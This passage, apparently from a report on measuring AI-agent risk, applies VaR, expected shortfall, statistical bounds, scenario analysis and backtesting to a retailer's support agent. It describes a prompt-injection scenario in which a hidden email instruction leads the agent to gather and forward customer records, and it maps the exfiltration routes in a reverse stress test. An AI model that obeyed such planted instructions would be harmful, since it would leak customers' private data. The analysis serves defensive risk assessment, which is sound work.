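Calculating the expected loss doesn't require simulation. It is the probability of success times the mean of the triangular distribution, which is the sum of its three values divided by 3. For personal data without controls, this is 51/52 × $185,000, or about $181,400, compared with the published figure of $181,223. The next table repeats the calculation for all five attacks together.

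| Control | Simulated expected loss | Probability × average cost | Published return on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | $313,645 | |
| Access control | $18,966 | $19,200 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $134,458 | 5.97 |
| Guardrails | $312,256 | $313,746 | 0.05 |

The small return for guardrails is simulation noise. With guardrails, no type of attack succeeded less often and divergence succeeded slightly more often, so the exact calculation gives a small increase in expected loss. The simulated saving of $1,456 comes mostly from random variation in the cost of personal-data leaks. The average cost of these leaks has a standard error of about $1,100 after 10,000 runs.

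These figures are expected losses per attack scenario, not per year, because the calculation doesn't include how often attacks happen. But Moulton and colleagues call the $30,000 an annualized cost, so the return of 9.83 is correct only for a company that faces each of the five attacks once a year. If the company faced each attack once every ten years, access control would return 98 cents for each dollar spent. A risk manager would need to multiply each loss by the attack's yearly frequency before comparing the result with a yearly budget.

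The result for access control also depends heavily on how the researchers modeled it. They made the sensitive lines unreachable, so the model had no personal data to leak. This is a good reason to withhold data an agent doesn't need, but the retailer's agent needs customer records to do its job. The retailer would want to know how often access control lets one customer see another's record, or refuses a customer who is entitled to an answer. The researchers assume that such controls can reduce failures without making the service less useful.

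### What a clean test does to the tail

Moulton and colleagues also plotted the chance that the loss exceeds each possible amount. Risk analysts call this a loss exceedance curve, and the 99% VaR is the amount at which it falls to 1%. With access control, the chance of a personal-data leak is 1.9%, so there is a 98.1% chance of no loss and the 95% VaR is zero. For the 99% VaR, the chance of a leak times the chance that it costs more than x has to equal 1%:

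(1/52) × P(cost > x) = 0.01

The cost must therefore exceed x in 52% of leaks, which gives x ≈ $160,000.

Now suppose the researchers had made 500 attempts instead of 50, again without a success.

| Test result | Estimated chance of a leak | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 50 | 1.9% | $3,558 | about $160,000 | about $273,000 |
| 0 successes in 500 | 0.2% | $369 | $0 | about $37,000 |

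Both rows describe the same service and assume the same cost of a leak. Testing the service for longer reduces the 99% VaR from $160,000 to zero, which a manager might mistake for an improvement in security. The VaR from the shorter test could also be too low. By the rule of three, 50 attempts without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of almost 6%, at which even the 95% VaR would be about $62,000.

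The analyst also decides where the tail of the loss distribution ends. No simulated leak can cost more than $500,000, however many times the simulation runs. A payment limit could justify such a maximum for the retailer's refund tool, but a leak of customer records has no comparable limit.

*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a procedure for approving company agents, sets stricter reporting rules. A single estimate of CVaR is not enough for approval, and a figure that depends on one assumed recovery cost must be labeled as conditional on that assumption. If the sample is too small to give a precise enough upper bound, the evidence is insufficient to approve the agent. Under these rules, a company could still use Moulton and colleagues' results to compare controls, but it couldn't treat $18,966 as a measured loss.

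### One agent or two

VaR has another weakness when losses are rare and large. Suppose an agent has a 0.8% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss and otherwise causes none. The chance of no loss is 99.2%, so the 99% VaR is zero. The 99% ES averages the worst 1% of outcomes, which consists of the 0.8% with a loss and another 0.2% without one:

(0.8% × $20 million + 0.2% × $0) / 1% = $16 million

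Now suppose the company runs two such agents that fail independently. The chance that neither fails is 0.992², or 98.4%. This is below 99%, so the VaR of the pair is $20 million. The 0.0064% chance that both fail raises the ES slightly above $20 million.

If the agents always fail together, perhaps because they share a flawed model, there is a 0.8% chance of losing $40 million and a 99.2% chance of losing nothing. The VaR is back to zero, while the ES is $32 million.

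| | Average yearly loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $160,000 | $0 | $16 million |
| Two independent agents | $320,000 | $20 million | about $20.1 million |
| Two agents that fail together | $320,000 | $0 | $32 million |

VaR ranks the two pairs in the wrong order for a company that worries about very large losses. It assigns no risk to the pair that could lose $40 million in 0.8% of years, and a high figure to the pair that almost never loses more than $20 million.

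The independent pair also breaks a rule that many people would expect a risk measure to follow. Each agent alone has a VaR of zero, but together they have a VaR of $20 million. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath required that combining two sources of loss should never give a risk larger than the sum of the separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Here X and Y are the two losses and ρ is the risk measure. This property is called subadditivity, and ES always has it. In the example, the separate ES figures add up to $32 million, while the combined ES is $20.1 million for the independent pair and $32 million for the pair that fails together.

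Subadditivity matters when a company sets limits for each department. Suppose the company approves any agent with a 99% VaR of zero, and a hundred departments each install one like the agent in the example. Every agent passes, but if they fail independently, there is a 55% chance of at least one $20 million loss in a year. If the company instead adds up the departments' ES figures, the total is never lower than the ES of all the agents together. The total is therefore safe to use as a limit, though it can be far too high when failures are independent.

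This guarantee applies only if the separate figures reflect how the agents behave when they operate side by side. If the company connects two agents so that a compromised one can send instructions to the other, both loss distributions change and the company has to estimate them again.

ES also changes more smoothly than VaR when the estimated probability is wrong. If the chance of the $20 million loss is 0.9% instead of 1.1%, the 99% VaR falls from $20 million to zero, while the ES falls from $20 million to $18 million. But ES still requires a good estimate. If the true chance is 0.2%, the ES is only $4 million. As long as the chance of the loss is below 1%, the 99% ES is a hundred times the expected loss, so a fourfold error in the probability causes a fourfold error in the ES.

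### Why banks moved to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with ES for market risk in 2012 and adopted the change in 2016, mainly because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile. The committee also lowered the probability level from 99% to 97.5%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with a 99% VaR of 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and a 97.5% ES of 2.34. The 97.5% ES is typically higher than the 99% VaR when very large losses are more common than under a normal distribution.

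The 97.5% level isn't necessarily suitable for agents. Both pairs in the example have a 97.5% ES of $12.8 million. The worst 2.5% of outcomes contain every loss for each pair, so the ES depends only on the average loss, which is the same for both. At 99%, their ES differs. For agents with very rare losses, a company may need an even higher level to see whether failures are likely to coincide, but higher levels also require estimates of rarer events.

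### Adding the model's uncertainty

An agent's own uncertainty might also serve as a warning. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a measure that multiplies this uncertainty by the size of possible losses:

BaR_t = H_t × (1 + D_t) × CVaR_0.95,t

H_t measures how evenly the system distributes probability over several possible states of the world at time t. It ranges from 0, when one state has all the probability, to 1, when every state has the same probability. D_t measures how much this distribution has changed since the previous period.

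Dixon tested the measure on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large American companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A language model estimated the probability that markets were in each of four states, from favorable to crisis. A statistical filter smoothed these estimates, and a fixed rule used them to set how much of the fund to hold or sell short. The measure peaked between March and June 2025, which included turmoil over tariffs.

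This behavior is plausible for an indicator of market uncertainty, but the formula has a serious flaw as a measure of an agent's risk. If the agent is certain, H_t and the measure are both zero, no matter how wrong the agent is or how much it could lose. Dixon acknowledges that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky, but includes no attacker in the study and leaves adversarial prompts to future work. An attacker who makes the retailer's agent certain of a false claim could lower the measure just as a loss becomes more likely.

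### Bounds that need no assumed distribution

Some methods can put an upper limit on VaR without any assumption about the shape of the loss distribution. Suppose the retailer runs its agent on 299 independent test conversations and records the loss from each one. Let q be the unknown 99% VaR for a single conversation. If losses vary continuously, the chance that one test loss falls below q is 99%, so the chance that all 299 do is

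0.99^299 ≈ 4.95%

There is therefore a 95% chance that the largest of the 299 losses is at least q, so the retailer can use that loss as an upper bound on q. If some losses are tied, for example because many are zero, the confidence is at least as high. With 473 conversations, the retailer could use the second-largest loss instead, which makes the bound less sensitive to one extreme result.

The calculation is closely related to the rule of three. It covers only the loss from a single conversation, and to bound the loss for a year in the same way, the retailer would need to observe losses from 299 independent years. It could instead try to show that the chance of a leak in a year is below 1%, so that leaks don't affect the 99% VaR. But with 240,000 conversations a year, that would take about 72 million test conversations without a leak.

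ES is harder to bound, because a single enormous loss outside the test could make it arbitrarily large. The usual solution is to assume a maximum loss M. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) does this for decision rules written by language models, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With n test losses and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the true share of losses above any amount is at most the share in the test plus

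ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The bound then assigns the loss M to the worst ε of outcomes, since the test may have missed them. With 10,000 runs and δ = 5%, ε is 1.2%. If all the runs were clean and M is $200,000, the 95% ES for one run is at most

1.2% × $200,000 / 5% ≈ $49,000

This is very cautious. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs limit the failure rate to 0.03%, which gives an upper bound of about $1,200. The inequality gives a looser bound because it has to hold for every possible loss level at once. Both bounds are proportional to the assumed maximum, M. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* can calculate M from the longest workloads its rules might face, and the retailer can calculate it from a payment limit if its software enforces one.

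### Choosing instructions with a bound

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses such bounds to choose a model's standing instructions. A company tests several sets of instructions, calculates an upper bound on the risk of each, and discards any set whose bound is too high. From the rest, it can choose the set that gives the most helpful answers. The method builds on *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), which bounds the whole loss distribution and uses that to bound VaR, CVaR and related measures.

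In their main example, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 sets of instructions for a chatbot on 3,500 user messages. A second model scored each answer for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05. The set with the highest average helpfulness missed this target on separate test data, while the set their method chose met it. A 92.5% target still allows up to 1,500 answers over the limit in the retailer's 20,000 monthly conversations, which would be reasonable for rude replies but not for leaks.

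Testing more sets of instructions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A simple correction is to divide the accepted chance of error equally among them. With 20 sets and a total chance of 5%, each set gets 0.25%. If the retailer used the largest test loss as its bound, it would need 597 conversations for each set instead of 299.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controls the answers instead of the instructions. The system generates several answers to a message and rejects those that an automated scorer rates above a cutoff. The cutoff is set using human ratings, so the risk limit holds even if the automated scorer is inaccurate, though a poor scorer makes the system reject more answers and cost more to run. In a test with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, all the versions tested kept the CVaR of toxicity within the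 chosen limits. However, the test used a second automated scorer in place of human raters, and the highest CVaR level tested was 90%.

The version of the method that rejected the fewest answers has a guarantee that is only approximate unless the sample is very large, while the guarantees of the more cautious versions hold for any sample size. This difference could matter to a company interested in the worst 1% of outcomes, because even a large test contains few such outcomes.

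### Bounds under attack

Zollo and colleagues measured what happens to such a bound when the test cases don't represent the cases in use. They had 40,000 scored conversations from ordinary use and 38,961 unscored messages that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The bound on median toxicity calculated from the ordinary conversations was 0.00078, slightly too low for the hostile messages, whose actual median was 0.00083. After they reweighted the ordinary conversations to resemble the hostile ones, the bound rose to 0.01541, which was high enough but nearly 19 times the actual value.

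The reweighting needs a sample of the hostile messages. Zollo and colleagues point out that a company is unlikely to be able to sample from a truly adversarial distribution, because real attackers are not easy to anticipate. Their bound therefore covers only messages like those the testers wrote.

Related methods for tool calls have the same difficulty. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) limits the risk from the individual fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email, when the agent may have read injected text. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the test cases and the new cases carries no information. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker.

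*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests ten ways of deciding when a model should act, using medical and mathematical questions arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders. A standard method, conformal risk control, exceeded the permitted error rate in at least some runs for 4 of the 16 orders. The paper's proposed method never exceeded it, but for 9 of the orders it kept the model from acting at all. A retailer's agent restricted in this way would process no refunds. The test also only rearranged existing questions, so it does not cover attackers who write new ones. When inputs can change without restriction and there are no data on the new ones, Zollo and colleagues see no clear way to give a useful bound.

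## Scenario analysis and stress testing

When no test can bound a loss, a company can still work out how the loss would happen. Banks do this because they have few records of rare events. A loss that occurs once in fifty years on average has an 18% chance of appearing in ten years of records. But a bank's staff may know who can approve a payment, how long a false one would go unnoticed and what it would cost to correct. Scenario analysis uses this knowledge by splitting the loss into steps that people can judge separately.

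One way to estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure is to break it into smaller failures, give each one a probability and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The approach works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is easier for a reactor than for a model that takes arbitrary input from strangers.

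### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose the retailer also lets its agent answer the customer-service mailbox. The analyst first names an attacker and a goal, in this case a criminal who wants to sell customer records. The criminal sends emails with a hidden instruction telling the agent to look up customers and forward their details to an outside address. A different attacker would need different estimates, since an angry customer might send only one such email, while a criminal might send hundreds.

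The analyst then lists the steps from the email to the loss and estimates the probability of each, assuming the previous steps have succeeded. The figures here are invented.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack campaigns per year | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| The hidden text reaches the agent | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| The agent then follows it at least once | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| The agent then collects other customers' records | 40% | 60% | 90% |
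| The records then leave before anything stops them | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| **Leaks per year** | 0.00032 | 0.0288 | 2.6 |
| Records lost per leak | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per leak, at $200 per record | $40,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| **Expected loss per year** | $13 | $5,760 | $2.6 million |

The central estimate is one leak in about 35 years, roughly a fifth of the 0.132 leaks a year that the retailer's loss table assumes from all causes, so the estimate is at least compatible with the table. The 5% applies to a whole campaign, so it should come from an attack success rate for as many attempts as the criminal would make.

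The word "then" in the table matters because the outgoing email filter's miss rate depends on which campaigns reach it. Suppose 90% of campaigns are crude and 10% are skilled. The agent follows 1% of the crude campaigns and 41% of the skilled ones, and the filter would miss 4% of the crude campaigns and 48% of the skilled ones. Over all campaigns, the agent follows 5% and the filter would miss 8.4%. But most of the campaigns that reach the filter are skilled, so it misses 40% of the campaigns that reach it. An analyst who used the filter's overall miss rate would underestimate the risk almost fivefold.

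Multiplying all the low values together, or all the high ones, gives extreme results. The 90% range for the expected loss is about $350 to $96,000 a year if each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, each range covers 90% of the plausible values, and the errors are independent. The mean is about $24,000, four times the central estimate, because the distribution extends much further above the central estimate than below it. The range is wider if the errors are related, for instance because the analyst has misjudged how skilled criminals are.

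Finally, the analyst varies one assumption at a time, holding the others at their central values. The expected loss varies between $1,152 and $28,800 depending on the chance that the agent follows the instruction. The number of records lost has the same effect, and the number of campaigns has almost as large an effect. The retailer can narrow the range for the agent's behavior by testing, and the range for records lost by checking what limits its software enforces, but it has no comparable way to find out how many campaigns criminals will launch.

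### Where the estimates come from

The retailer's staff would probably guess these numbers in a meeting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful procedure. The paper is about criminals who use AI to attack other people's computers, not attacks on a company's own agent, but the retailer could use much of the procedure.

They begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack method, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They narrow these down by dropping implausible ones and favoring those that have historical precedents or that AI is likely to help most. For each remaining scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They first do this for attackers without AI, using incident reports and past cases, and have a specialist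 review the figures.

Next they estimate how much AI would change each figure. Since there is little direct evidence, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. These estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to probability, so they can convert a new model's score into a new risk estimate without interviewing the experts again.

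The interviews follow the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately, without having to agree.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion study of nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 specialists, of whom nine took part. Each had to consider ten quantities at five levels of AI ability for a single scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The researchers therefore also tried simulating experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security professionals and asking it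 for estimates and reasons.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts in some cases expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Agreement on the individual probabilities is therefore weak evidence that simulated experts can replace human ones. Jackson and colleagues also point to a circularity in using language models to estimate the risks of language models.

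Murray and colleagues combine the estimates by fitting a probability distribution to each answer and running a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's distributions. The retailer should do the same, so that no run mixes answers from different experts. Suppose one of its experts expects a single skilled campaign a year with a 25% chance that the agent follows the instruction, or 0.25 successes a year. Another expects 16 clumsy campaigns with a 1% chance each, or 0.16 successes a year. Combining the second expert's 16 campaigns with the first expert's 25% would give four successes a year, which neither expert believes.

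The simulation carries the experts' uncertainty about average values through to the total. But an expert who puts the average leak at between 200 and 5,000 records hasn't estimated how bad the worst leak in a hundred could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few losses are enormous, and recommend modeling such losses separately. To calculate VaR or ES, the retailer would need a distribution of costs for individual leaks as well as the average.

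These benchmarks don't apply to the retailer's scenario because they measure how well a model can hack, whereas the retailer's model is the target. A higher score means more dangerous criminals in the other scenarios, but a more capable model might be better at resisting hidden instructions. The closest equivalent for the retailer is how often attacks on the model succeed in a similar deployment. The retailer also has no long history of attacks on agents, although its experience with phishing emails sent to employees might help it estimate the number of campaigns.

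### Attack trees and vulnerability scores

The email is one way to steal the retailer's records. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, such as an email or a warranty form. Others join steps that the attacker must complete together or in order.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws such trees for a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools. The trees cover three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Under prompt injection, for instance, the tree lists five ways to gain control of what the model reads, including a stolen login, malware on a clinician's computer and a malicious user. The attacker must then deliver text that the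 model follows.

To compare the branches, they use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with which security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Its exploitability score describes how easy a flaw is to use:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. Where possible, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values from published flaws that resemble the step. They give a set of alternative steps the highest score among them, since the attacker can choose the easiest, and a set of steps that must all succeed the lowest. They then add a harm score, which is 3.60 for each of the three goals.

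Thirteen of the 15 main branches received the same total score, 7.5. Most of the attacks work over the internet, are fairly simple and need neither access rights nor a user's help, so they share an exploitability score of 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the scores as "primarily a ranking and comparison tool" and warn that equal scores don't mean equivalent risks.

The scores are not probabilities. A score of 7.5 doesn't mean a 75% chance of an attack, and an exploitability of 3.89 rather than 2.22 doesn't mean an attack is 1.75 times as likely. The rules for combining scores also differ from those for combining probabilities. Ten independent steps that each succeed half the time will all succeed about once in 1,000 tries, but under the lowest-score rule, ten equally easy steps score the same as one. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give the attacker a 19% chance overall, but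 under the highest-score rule, the second route doesn't raise the score.

This can distort decisions about controls. In the medical example, strengthening all five points of access lowers the total score for prompt injection from 7.5 to 5.3. Also requiring human approval for high-impact actions leaves it at 5.3, because the lowest score already comes from the access step. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, since it discourages paying for a control that doesn't lower exploitability further. But if human approval stopped half of the remaining attacks, it would halve the probability of harm without changing the score.

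Even without the scores, the trees show where several attacks pass through the same component, so one control could stop them all. The retailer could draw a tree with the email scenario as one branch and put its own conditional probabilities on the steps.

### Red-teaming as a stress test

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system with its owner's consent. Suppose the retailer hires a team that extracts 1,000 customer records on the third day, after 400 attempts. The retailer learns which safeguards failed and that the whole chain can work with current permissions, but not how often this will happen, because that depends on how many real attackers there will be, how skilled they are and whether they will persist for three days.

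A bank stress test can estimate what a 40% fall in house prices would cost without estimating the chance of such a fall. A red team likewise creates severe conditions without showing how likely they are. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks and other evaluations. They consider these most useful for showing that a capability exists, rather than how likely or serious its use would be in practice.

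Red-team results can still improve a scenario. If the filter let through 12 of the agent's 20 attempts to email records out, the central estimate of 40% for that step looks too low, at least for attackers like the testers. If the team extracted no records, the retailer has learned only that this team failed in the time it had.

Stress tests can also include faults that occur without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends introducing faults, such as delayed responses, corrupted results or tools that contradict each other, wherever one component passes work to another, and checking whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The retailer could make its payment system report a timeout after each refund has gone through. An agent that retries three times would then pay $2,000 instead of $500. If the fault lasted through a weekend with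 200 refund requests at the $500 limit, the extra cost would be $300,000. The retailer can compare that sum with its cash reserves without knowing how often payment systems fail this way.

### Working back from a leak of every record

A scenario begins with an attack, so it can cover only attacks that someone has thought of. For a reverse stress test, the retailer might start from the theft of all 300,000 customer records through the agent, which is possible only under these conditions:

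all records leak = (unlimited lookups OR bulk export) AND (email to any address OR replies in chat) AND (no automatic stop)

Suppose the agent has all of these permissions, including an export function that the developers added for a trial and forgot. An attacker can then choose from four combinations.

| How the agent reads the records | How they leave | What a full leak takes |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup at a time | Email | 300,000 lookups and 6,000 emails of 50 records |
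| One lookup at a time | Chat | 300,000 lookups and thousands of long replies |
| Bulk export | Email | one export and one attachment |
| Bulk export | Chat | one export and one download link |

At one lookup per second, the slow route takes about three and a half days in a single conversation, or two hours in 40 conversations at once, while the export takes minutes. In fault-tree analysis, the standard method for tracing a failure back to its causes, a minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the failure but would not be if any one event were removed. The retailer has to block every minimal cut set to prevent the outcome. Restricting email to known addresses would block two of the four sets but leave the chat open.

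This analysis needs no probabilities because it assumes that an attacker can make the model do anything its permissions allow. If the software blocks lookups beyond 100 a day in total and the agent has no export function, stealing all 300,000 records through the agent would take more than eight years, however persuasive the hidden instruction is. That conclusion still holds if the model changes or a new kind of prompt injection appears, whereas an attack success rate would have to be measured again.

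The analysis needs an accurate list of what the agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory for each agent that lists the inputs it trusts, its tools, the approvals those tools require, its logging and the external actions it can take. Someone working backward would start with the external actions and ask which data could reach each one. But an inventory can miss indirect routes like those in the Binance theft and the Medicare breach.

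A reverse stress test also doesn't show which problem to fix first. Almost any useful agent could contribute to some unacceptable outcome, and removing every permission involved might leave a company with no agent. To decide which permissions to remove, the company needs at least a rough idea of which routes attackers would find and what it would lose without each tool.

### Omissions, anchoring and false precision

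The most serious objection to scenario analysis is that it omits risks outside the chosen scenarios. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. They consider such figures useful for comparing countermeasures but less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection favors historically common attacks, but defend this choice for a twelve-month forecast. That defense is weaker for agents, because they have a short history and a company may change their tools several times a year.

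Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues asked a security specialist to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process works. But they had warned the specialist that some values might be false. The specialist gave only one counterestimate, proposing 60% for a best guess they had raised from 50% to 85%. This could be an honest opinion or the result of anchoring. The specialist said only that another value, raised from 70% to 90%, felt "a little high". Without the warning, a reviewer might well have accepted both. The retailer can reduce anchoring by collecting estimates before anyone sees a proposed value.

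Splitting a scenario into more steps can make the estimate look more accurate than it is. The retailer's $5,760, for example, looks like an accounting figure but is the product of six guesses. Each step is easier to judge, but the analyst has to specify exactly how the attack proceeds and may exclude routes that an expert's broader estimate would have covered. More steps also create more possible dependencies. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45, while most current models assume that none are. They warn that adding fine detail to poor data gives a false sense of accuracy.

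Defenders of the method largely accept this. In the companion study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "significant". Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before it has numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and the steps that matter most. Two models with very different loss estimates may still identify the same countermeasure as best.

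The email scenario partly supports this argument. Suppose the retailer limits a leak to 200 records instead of 1,000. At $200 per record, this cuts the expected loss by 80%, whether there is one campaign a year or 16 and whether the agent follows 1% of them or 25%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident in the limit without trusting the $5,760 estimate, unless attackers respond by running more campaigns. It can't use the same reasoning to decide how much money to set aside, because that depends on the absolute loss, which ranges from hundreds of dollars to nearly $100,000 even on favorable assumptions.

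The list of assumptions is also useful after the meeting. A developer who wants to let the agent open 5,000 records at a time can see from it that the leak estimate was based on 1,000. If the list also names the person responsible for each assumption, the developer knows whom to tell.

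## Checking a risk figure against later losses

A company that records a risk estimate can later compare it with what happened. Banks do this for market risk every trading day. In a backtest of a one-day VaR at 99%, they count the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR. This should happen on about one day in a hundred, or about 2.5 exceedances in a year of 250 trading days.

The actual number of exceedances varies by chance. Even if the VaR is right and the days are independent, there is an 8% chance of none in a year and an 11% chance of five or more. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tied the count to the capital a bank must hold, and the Committee still sorts results into three zones. The multiplier in the table scales the capital requirement. The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone for an accurate VaR and for one that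 losses exceed twice as often as they should.

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the VaR is accurate | Chance if losses exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A red result almost certainly means the model is wrong, but a green one is weak evidence that it is right. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result in a given year.

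The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a more formal test in 1995. For x exceedances in n days and an expected rate p, it calculates

LR = 2 [ x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p)) ]

LR measures how much better the observed rate x/n fits the data than p does. If the VaR is accurate, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With n = 250 and p = 1%, six exceedances give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the VaR at seven or more. It also rejects a VaR with no exceedances (LR = 5.03), because such a VaR is probably too high. The approximation is rough for so few events, so an accurate VaR fails the test about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, mostly in years with no exceedances.

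The test does not account for timing, so five exceedances in one week count the same as five spread over the year. For an agent, however, the cluster might mean that someone has found a working attack.

### Mistaken refunds

Backtesting works well for an agent's small, frequent mistakes. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly grants an average of six $30 refunds a day, and staff find them all in a nightly check. These losses are far too small to count as a serious incident. If the mistakes are independent, the daily 99% VaR is 12 refunds, or $360.

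If a model update raises the average to nine a day, losses exceed $360 on 12% of days instead of 0.9%. The chance of at least three such days in the first 30 is then 74%, compared with about 1 in 400 before the update. The retailer can therefore discover within weeks that its old figure no longer applies.

The agent also works at weekends, so a year gives 365 observations. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, derives the zone limits for other sample sizes from binomial probabilities. Under the Basel criteria, amber would start at seven exceedances in 365 days and red at thirteen.

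The Basel Committee requires banks to backtest against both actual results and hypothetical ones, which show what the previous day's positions would have earned if the bank hadn't traded. Comparing the two helps a bank tell a bad model from a changed portfolio. The retailer could do something similar by keeping a copy of the agent it assessed and running each day's requests through it with real payments switched off. If the live agent's losses exceed the VaR day after day and the copy's don't, the likely cause is a change to the agent since the assessment. This comparison is less exact than a bank's because the copy works from recorded requests, so it can't get an answer if it asks the customer something the live agent didn't.

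### One observation a year

A yearly figure is harder to check, especially at the 99.9% level that banks once used for operational risk. Each year provides only one observation, and losses should exceed a 99.9% figure in about one year in a thousand. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 3,000 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exceedance.

A shorter record is unlikely to reveal a bad figure. If the 99.9% VaR is accurate, there is a 99% chance that losses won't exceed it in any of ten years. If the true chance of exceeding it is ten times higher, at 1% a year, there is still a 90% chance of ten years without such a loss.

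Pooling the records of 3,000 companies would provide 3,000 company-years of data in a single year. But the companies would need to have similar deployments and independent losses, and companies that share a model may all suffer losses from the same flaw.

A yearly VaR is also hard to check because the agent can change during the year. A bank's portfolio changes too, but the bank recalculates its VaR every day, so each figure applies to roughly the portfolio it describes. A yearly figure has to cover changes that nobody has decided on yet. The retailer may assess an agent in January, then replace its model and give it new tools while attackers invent new tricks. If the year ends with a loss above the VaR, the January estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right for the agent as it was in January.

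### Why the Basel Committee gave up on internal models

Banks tried to model rare operational losses for more than a decade. The Basel II rules of 2004 introduced the advanced measurement approach, which let a bank calculate its capital for operational risk from its own model if the result met a standard comparable to a 99.9% confidence level over one year. The bank had to use other banks' losses, scenario analysis and an assessment of its business and controls. It also needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. The bank's estimate of the loss in the worst year out of a thousand therefore depended heavily on the curve its analysts fitted and how far they extended it.

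The Basel Committee proposed abandoning the approach in March 2016 and did so in its reforms of December 2017. In the 2016 proposal, the committee objected to the approach's inherent complexity and to the wide range of modeling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and weakened confidence in their capital ratios. In its summary of the 2017 reforms, it added that during the financial crisis some banks had too little operational risk capital to cover their losses, and that those losses, from causes such as misconduct and inadequate systems and controls, had shown how hard it was to estimate the necessary capital with internal models.

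The objection about comparability applies just as strongly to agents. In the earlier simulation, two assumptions about the cost of leaks had the same average but gave yearly 99% ES figures of $371,000 and $1.47 million. The retailer has to compare figures only across its own departments, not across companies as a bank regulator does. Even so, a manager who wants an agent approved has a reason to choose the assumption that gives the lower figure.

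The committee's point about misconduct and controls also applies to agents. Many agent losses will come from decisions such as giving an agent too much access or ignoring a warning, and a curve fitted to past losses can't predict those decisions. It is harder to say whether reserves for agents would also prove too low, because there is no comparable history of reserves and later losses.

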